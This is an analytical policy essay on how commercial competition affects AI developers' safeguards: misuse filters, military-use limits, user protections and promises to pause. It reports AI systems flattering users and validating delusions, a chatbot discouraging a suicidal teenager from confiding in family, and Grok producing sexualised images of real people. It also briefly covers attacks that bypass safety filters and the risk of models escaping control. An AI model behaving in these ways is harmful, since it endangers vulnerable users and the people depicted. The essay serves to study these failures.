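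The most important reason may be that the filters let developers sell models they would otherwise have had to hold back. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI's earlier framework ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, whereas the April 2025 version allowed the release of a model rated High if it had suitable safeguards. Three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on that basis. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* calls this the first time that OpenAI's argument for a model's safety depended on safeguards and not just on the model's lack of dangerous abilities.

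Competition makes filters more valuable to a developer that won't release a dangerous model without filters, because better filters let the developer launch sooner. Anthropic's Fable ranked first on an independent index of AI ability even with its filters on, including the fallback to Opus 4.8, and scored four points higher than Opus 4.8. Anthropic could therefore sell Fable widely without giving up its lead.

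Restricted access can also generate revenue directly. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. But it committed $100 million in usage credits, so the programme wasn't simply a way to charge more for a scarce product.

The filters strengthen the case that a safeguard's vulnerability depends more on whether it delays a launch than on whom it protects. OpenAI improved its protections against biological misuse in the same year that testers complained about having only days to test. Both safeguards protect outsiders, but pre-release tests delay a launch, while filters can make one possible. The filters would lose much of their commercial value if the developer became willing to launch without protection.

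### Models that anyone can download

The filters on ChatGPT and Claude don't protect anyone from an equally capable model without filters. Google DeepMind (2025) warned that people with access to a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards. An attacker may not even need to remove them, because simple attacks got past the safeguards on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which had refused direct requests.

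Breaking a closed model's protections can also make the model less useful. Some of the attacks Anthropic studied cut Claude's score on a test of advanced science from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent. An attacker might therefore do better with an older open model that works normally. Other attacks did less damage, and Anthropic thought attackers could probably find methods that preserved more of the model's ability.

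Closed-model filters are most useful while open models remain less capable, and their value depends on what defenders do with that time. In Project Glasswing, companies used Mythos Preview to look for flaws they could repair. In biology, OpenAI has called for better screening of DNA orders and earlier detection of new diseases. These measures would help whatever model an attacker used, but they take longer than changing a filter.

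A developer that publishes a model's weights can also leave dangerous material out of its training data. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes removing hazardous biological material from the training data.

A gap in a model's knowledge is present in every copy of its weights, unlike a filter, which runs separately. But someone with enough skill and computing power could try to train the missing material back in.

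## Limits on military use

Limits on military use, unlike filters against biological weapons, block something that a large paying customer wants. They protect people whom an army or intelligence agency might watch or kill. A military buyer might look for an AI company with looser limits, like the New York driver looking for a garage that will pass a dirty car.

The prediction about third parties implies that limits on military use should erode. If only delay and invisibility made safeguards vulnerable, these limits would last, because they don't delay a release and the customer can read them in the contract.

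### Four developers loosen their rules

Between January 2024 and February 2025, four leading American developers made more room for military or intelligence work.

| Date | Developer | Earlier rule | New rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No using its services to "develop or use weapons" | Clearer rules, and some national security work suits its mission |
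| June 2024 | Anthropic | One usage policy for all customers | Exceptions for selected agencies, such as analysing foreign intelligence | Beneficial government uses |
| November 2024 | Meta | No "military, warfare" or espionage uses of its Llama models | An exemption for American agencies and their contractors | American open models should do better than China's |
| February 2025 | Google | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of forbidden uses | Democracies should lead in AI |

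Meta had an unusual argument for its change, which only works for models that anyone can download. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta called this unauthorised, but it couldn't take the weights back. Its licence therefore restricted the American military, which would be expected to obey it, more than China's.

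Google made its pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, which used its AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. When the company removed the pledge, its executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis pointed to global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Competition is a reason to work with democratic armies, but it doesn't settle what those armies should be allowed to do. Dario Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead, but in January 2026 he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

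Three of the four changes came before Donald Trump returned to office and before DeepSeek released R1, so neither event can explain the general trend. None of the companies said it had changed its rules to win contracts, but all four had commercial reasons to do so. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

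Anthropic kept loosening its rules. By January 2026, its policy for military users also allowed offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Semafor reported that the armed forces used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without a human making the decision.

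Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can legally buy a lot of personal data, which an AI system could combine into detailed profiles of millions of people. A clause that permits only lawful uses would not prevent this.

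The department said it had no wish to do either. Its spokesman Sean Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mainly over who should decide which uses to allow. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) presents the government's argument that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. A senior official also recalled Anthropic suggesting that the department could phone for permission when it needed an exception, which seems unlikely to work in combat.

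But Anthropic had very little control in practice. Its limits existed only in the contract. The company could not see the military's prompts, enforce the limits technically, or switch Claude off once the department had installed it.

### From negotiation to blacklist

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

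Anthropic refused on 26 February, the same month it withdrew its promise to pause. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and went further, barring any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two limits.

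The department kept negotiating with Anthropic anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, the official who had written the case against the company emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic, according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's.

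The contract's wording is weaker. It allows "all lawful purposes", and its ban on the system directing autonomous weapons on its own applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits. Even so, the limits depend on rules the government wrote, whereas Anthropic wanted a ban that applied regardless of what the law allowed.

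After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's confused explanations had raised further doubts. Sceptics cited in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* thought the amended wording was still vague enough to permit surveillance.

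OpenAI, however, may be better able to enforce its limits. It runs the model in the cloud, keeps control of the filters, and has staff with security clearance working alongside the military. It argues that cloud-only access also rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model running on the weapon itself. These arrangements give OpenAI more ways to notice if the customer breaks a promise, but whether they protect the public better than the firmer promise Anthropic had depends on whether OpenAI would block a use that the department considered lawful.

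### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had designated it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law at issue in her court concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and concluded that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticising the administration. She also noted that the department could still choose another supplier.

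A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, applying a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not alter a model already in use, but it shaped each new version through training, and the military could not keep using an old one forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety.

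The broader definition could cover any developer that trains its own models. OpenAI can update the filters on the military's system at any time, which gives it more direct control than Anthropic ever had. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings remain in force. The California ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by military contractors, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) confirmed that it still stood after the appeal decision. The designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the department's own systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in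 Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### Rivals, foreign powers and the customer

Rivalry for contracts made Anthropic easy to replace. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. Those alternatives weakened Anthropic's bargaining position and the safety case for refusing, since another developer could do the work without the limits. OpenAI's timing fits this pressure, although the company said it also wanted to calm the dispute and had asked the department to offer all developers the same terms.

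Rivalry between states affected the argument more than the terms. OpenAI said the military needed strong models because potential adversaries were adopting AI, and Google and Meta had used similar reasoning. Actual war also helped the government in court. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But fear of foreign rivals can't explain why the department rejected these limits, since it said it didn't want the uses they ruled out.

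The government's threats were a different kind of pressure from competition. A private customer who dislikes a safeguard can buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help the department switch. The department also tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. The comparison is rough because Anthropic also sold to the military through contractors, but most of the threatened loss seems to have come from punishment rather than from a lost sale.

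The earlier policy changes are therefore better evidence about competition than the 2026 dispute. Developers dropped broad restrictions on military work before anyone threatened them, which is consistent with the third-party prediction. The dispute mainly shows how much pressure one company would withstand to keep the two limits it cared about most.

### What the limits cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its direct military business and some work elsewhere. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned in its October share-offering documents that, however the litigation ends, the dispute could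 lead customers to delay or abandon purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

Anthropic's public statements were calmer than its court filings. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. He was referring only to the formal designation, whereas the estimate of billions in losses assumed that the wider ban and boycott took effect. Even so, the company had reason to reassure its customers and to emphasise its losses in court.

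The government never fully stopped working with Anthropic. By April it was discussing how to use Claude Mythos Preview, and according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it. Hegseth had wanted Claude for its "exquisite capabilities", and a model that is hard to replace gives its developer some protection even against a hostile customer.

Ordinary users may have rewarded the company. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within a day of the ban, and in March the Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic had recently been gaining more than a million users a day. The timing suggests the publicity helped, but Claude may have been growing quickly anyway, and new users of a free app bring in little money unless they later pay.

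Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. This goodwill could help Anthropic compete with those companies for researchers, though people willing to sign a brief may not be willing to change jobs. Keeping the limits may have mattered even more to Anthropic's existing employees, since the company had told the government that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded.

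Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion by June, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*. The government cited the rising valuation as evidence that its measures had done little harm, but Lin replied that her injunction had been holding those measures back. The launch of more capable models that spring probably also contributed to the rise.

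Anthropic could also afford a long fight. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Losing several billion dollars of revenue would have hurt but not threatened its survival. A start-up that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse, even if its managers and staff felt just as strongly about the limits.

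## Protections for users

Companies will probably be slow to drop safeguards that protect their own customers, because customers who get hurt can leave or sue. This incentive may be weaker for chatbots. Some of the behaviour that harms users also keeps them coming back, so a developer that fixes it may lose business.

### The flattering update of April 2025

AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

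OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in training. The company scores the model's answers with several reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the update's changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

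For their investigation of the episode, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Their account and the company's agree on what OpenAI knew before the launch:

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |
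| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers thought the model felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None |

The safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with malicious users. The company's published model specification discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process didn't test for it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version did too much to prolong conversations and praised users excessively. OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

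Other users complained at once. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

Customers' complaints therefore led OpenAI to act quickly, but the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, as Altman acknowledged. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because it would lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

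OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials look good. This would be a stronger safeguard than before, and it can delay a release.

### When customers prefer the riskier product

In the earlier rule for keeping or dropping a safeguard, w, the extra money customers pay for the safeguard, is negative if they prefer the product without it.

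Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a chatbot less flattering costs $10 million and loses $90 million in revenue. A company that cares only about profit will make the change only if it saves at least $100 million in damages and lost business. If the company bears 5 percent of the harm, the change must prevent at least $2 billion of harm. If lawsuits raise that share to 50 percent, preventing $200 million is enough.

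OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use and harm go together. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused those outcomes. But a company that measures its success by daily visits could easily mistake a user's dependence for satisfaction.

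Someone a chatbot has talked into a delusion may not realise anything is wrong, unlike the New York drivers whose polluting cars passed inspection.

Some OpenAI staff had worried about this since 2020, when the company Replika was using OpenAI's technology for chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, found that the technology sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

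### The Character.AI and Raine lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to AI characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders. On 7 January 2026, a court filing showed that the founders and both companies had agreed to settle, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) calls the settlement a landmark for cases of harm from AI, but the settlement did not decide whether a developer is legally responsible for what its chatbot tells a child.

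The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

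Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging wrongful death, a defective product and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reports that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Liability could explain the difference, since copyright owners were already suing AI companies.

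In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm twice:

- **8 May 2024:** Five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse such conversations with one to let users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". The model still had to avoid encouraging self-harm.
- **12 February 2025:** OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations.

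The complaint alleges that OpenAI made these changes to increase engagement as it competed with Google and others. The first change has a reasonable defence, though, because a flat refusal can leave someone in distress feeling rejected. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for a week instead of months to beat Google's Gemini. This fits reports of a rushed final evaluation, but outside red teamers had worked on versions of the model for about ten weeks.

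More suits followed. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that by early 2026, a San Francisco judge had ordered 13 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated. The litigation moved slowly. Another judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

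### New protections for minors and people in distress

The Raines had asked for compulsory age checks, parental controls, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI soon moved towards the first two. By late November 2025, parents could receive an alert if their child showed signs of planning self-harm, and OpenAI was preparing age checks and a more restrictive model for teenagers. It had also begun searching for conversations about suicide and suggesting breaks during long sessions. In October it had updated the model to recognise distress better and calm the conversation.

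The lawsuit can't explain all of this. Earlier in August, before the Raines sued, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back against delusions. The April embarrassment, emails from users and the company's own research had already drawn attention to the problem.

Stanford psychiatrists and the child-safety group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems more often than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice, but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged after the Raine lawsuit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and later said it had made them more reliable.

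ChatGPT has so many users that even rare problems affect many people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people, though the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

Other companies blocked minors from using certain features. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, while Garcia's lawsuit was pending. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had an improved version. Fine Day Radio noted that the announcement came a week before Meta was due to stand trial over its apps' harms to children. Teenagers could still use Meta's general AI assistant.

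### Looser rules for adults

Some adults found the safer GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. Users could choose a friendlier personality, and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, reversing the policy it had adopted after its experience with Replika.

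The same month, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI. He told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

This is unusually direct evidence that competition can make a safeguard for customers less attractive to a company. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI removed one, because OpenAI could meet the memo's target without restoring the most dangerous behaviour, and it was still expanding its protections for people in crisis.

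Age checks make it easier for companies to loosen the rules for adults, much as misuse filters make it easier to launch a powerful model. They can protect teenagers and help a company sell more to adults. But they don't protect vulnerable adults, and a teenager misclassified as an adult gets the looser rules.

### Grok's images of real people

Unlike a flattering chatbot, which harms the person using it, Grok's sexualised images harmed other people. In late December 2025, users of X, the social network that xAI owns, began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results in public replies. Some of the people pictured used X, but closing their accounts would not have stopped anyone from altering their photographs.

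On 9 January 2026, X made the image tools in Grok's public replies available only to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. On 12 January, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced a separate investigation on 14 January.

That day X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block people from creating such images in places where they are illegal. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month, and the European Union later banned "nudification" apps.

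xAI therefore acted after two countries had blocked its product and others had threatened fines, but before any regulator had fined it over the images. Its first response, restricting the tools to subscribers, is what the third-party prediction would suggest, because it preserved the feature for the customers who paid.

### Why some fixes came faster

| Problem | Who was harmed | How others found out | Time from first signs to main fix |
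|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's April flattery | Users | Users posted the answers online | About 5 days |
| Grok's images | People in the photographs | Grok posted the images publicly | About 3 weeks |
| ChatGPT validating delusions and despair | Users | Emails, families and journalists | About 5 months, from March to August 2025 |

The people Grok harmed got a remedy sooner than many of ChatGPT's own users did. Public evidence of harm seems to have mattered more than whether the victim was a customer. ChatGPT's most dangerous conversations took place in private, and outsiders often learned of them only after someone had become seriously ill or died. One comparison can't establish a rule, however, and the fixes also differed in difficulty, since blocking a kind of image is simpler than changing how a model handles distress.

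These harms are still far easier to act on than most of the dangers developers test for. They appear within days or months, they have identifiable victims, and a conversation or image shows which company's product was involved. A newspaper can print the exchange and a lawyer can present it in court, although proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is much harder than proving what it wrote.

### The Meta settlement and the states' case against OpenAI

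On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. The settlement concerns Instagram and Facebook, not AI chatbots. The states accused Meta of designing features to drive compulsive use by young people, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting data from children under 13 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). A federal judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, 2026).

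The payments run over ten years, so they average at most $1.7 billion a year. That is less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The changes to the apps may cost more. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift.

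Competition influenced those terms. Meta (2026) argued that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". If YouTube and TikTok accept similar rules, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night-time block will grow from six hours to nine. About $5.3 billion of the money depends on those rivals adopting protections and making matching payments. Meta has an obvious interest in burdening its competitors, but the arrangement fits the prediction that companies keep costly safeguards longer when all their main rivals are bound by them too.

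State governments soon applied similar reasoning to AI. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general called chatbots "a comparable concern", according to Whitford and Miller (2026) in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to make them dependent.

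The complaints also cite insufficient testing before releases and OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Customers can't see either safeguard, and nobody could easily trace an injury to a shortage of chips for long-term research. But if a court finds that OpenAI misled the public about its safety work, neglecting that work could become expensive. A developer could also reduce this legal risk by promising less.

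## Promises to pause

A promise to pause doesn't delay a developer's releases until one of its models becomes too dangerous for the available safeguards. After that, it could delay them by months or years, longer than any test would. If competition first erodes the safeguards that cause the most delay, developers are likely to make these promises while the danger is distant and withdraw them as it gets closer.

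### Anthropic's 2023 promise and its exception

Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), describes the first as a public promise not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. If a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop. It defined the safeguards for the next levels in detail but left those for higher levels mostly undefined, because models that powerful were still several generations away.

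The first version had a narrow exception under which Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting government authorities. Its example was a case where a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help with defence.

METR had suggested a broader exception when it introduced safety frameworks that year. A developer could continue if its rivals were creating unacceptable danger and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

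### How competitor clauses spread

A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks had included some version of this idea by October 2025. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

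| Developer and date | How rivals affect its safeguards | Limits and later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It may lower them if another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protection | It must acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | It dropped this line in September 2025 but may still lower security if similar public models have less |
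| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model | Meta has not made clear how it applies this test |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust them if a rival releases a model with High or Critical ability and no comparable protection | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

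Anthropic broadened its exception three months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 did not start the trend. OpenAI added its clause after at least three other developers had published theirs, so copying is a plausible explanation, as is competition.

Meta's wording may be the loosest. Once any equally capable model exists elsewhere, Meta could argue that a catastrophe no longer depends on its own model, however dangerous that model is.

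### When a rival's weak safeguards justify lowering one's own

These clauses rest on the reasonable idea that blocking a dangerous request does little good if a rival's model will answer it. But Williams and colleagues argue that lowering a safeguard leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if three things are true:

- Attackers know that the rival's less protected model can help them.
- They can easily switch to it.
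- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

The first two are doubtful. Someone planning an attack may use the most famous chatbot without knowing that a more obscure one would be more helpful. The third is unlikely, since models have different strengths.

The idea fails for accidents, because harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot without certain protections seriously harms one user in a million each year. A rival with 10 million users would cause 10 cases a year. If a company with 90 million users removed the same protections, the total would rise to 100. Loss of control is similar, since two models that each have a 1 percent chance of escaping human control create roughly twice the danger of one.

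The developer must also judge its rival's model from outside. Anthropic couldn't determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it would struggle to do this for another company's model. Rivals may keep some safeguards secret. A company that wants to relax its protections also has an incentive to overestimate a rival's abilities and underestimate that rival's safeguards.

Even with accurate judgements, a single defector could lower standards across the industry if every company may fall back towards the least careful one. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival guarantees little. If the rival blocks half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI need only block slightly more than half, and if the rival blocks none, almost any filter would do. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is stronger, but the company itself decides whether an increase is meaningful.

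Small increases in risk can add up here too, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged about open models. If six companies in turn each raise total risk by 5 percent, the total ends up 34 percent higher, though each company could truthfully call its own contribution small.

Liability may discourage developers from using these clauses. A company that once installed a safeguard evidently knew about the risk, so it would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Blaming rivals may not help either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Precautions at one mine alone would not have saved the worker, but some courts would still hold every mine liable.

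### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version and dropped the promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but it moved protection against theft by governments into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also added regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that includes inventing much stronger security and keeping central records of all critical AI development. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and does not treat them as hard commitments.

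Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to promise strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them. It now promises weaker ones, and promises stronger ones only if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two conditional promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

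| Anthropic's position | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | Yes, until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No |

Anthropic makes no promise to pause in the situation where competition would put the most pressure on such a promise. This fits the predictions that safeguards erode most when rivals are close, and that restraint that sets a company back lasts longer when all the main rivals share it. The two remaining promises also require clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models, and Anthropic will rarely have that evidence.

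Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the two promises don't cover. This is a stated intention, and nobody could hold the company to it.

### Anthropic's reasons

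In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with pushing the company to build its filters against biological weapons and encouraging competitors to write similar frameworks. But it said three problems had made the rest of the policy unworkable.

The first was that thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

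Governments had also moved slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, some of the stronger safeguards were probably more than any single company could achieve. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

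The policy gives competition as the main reason for the change. If one developer paused while others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

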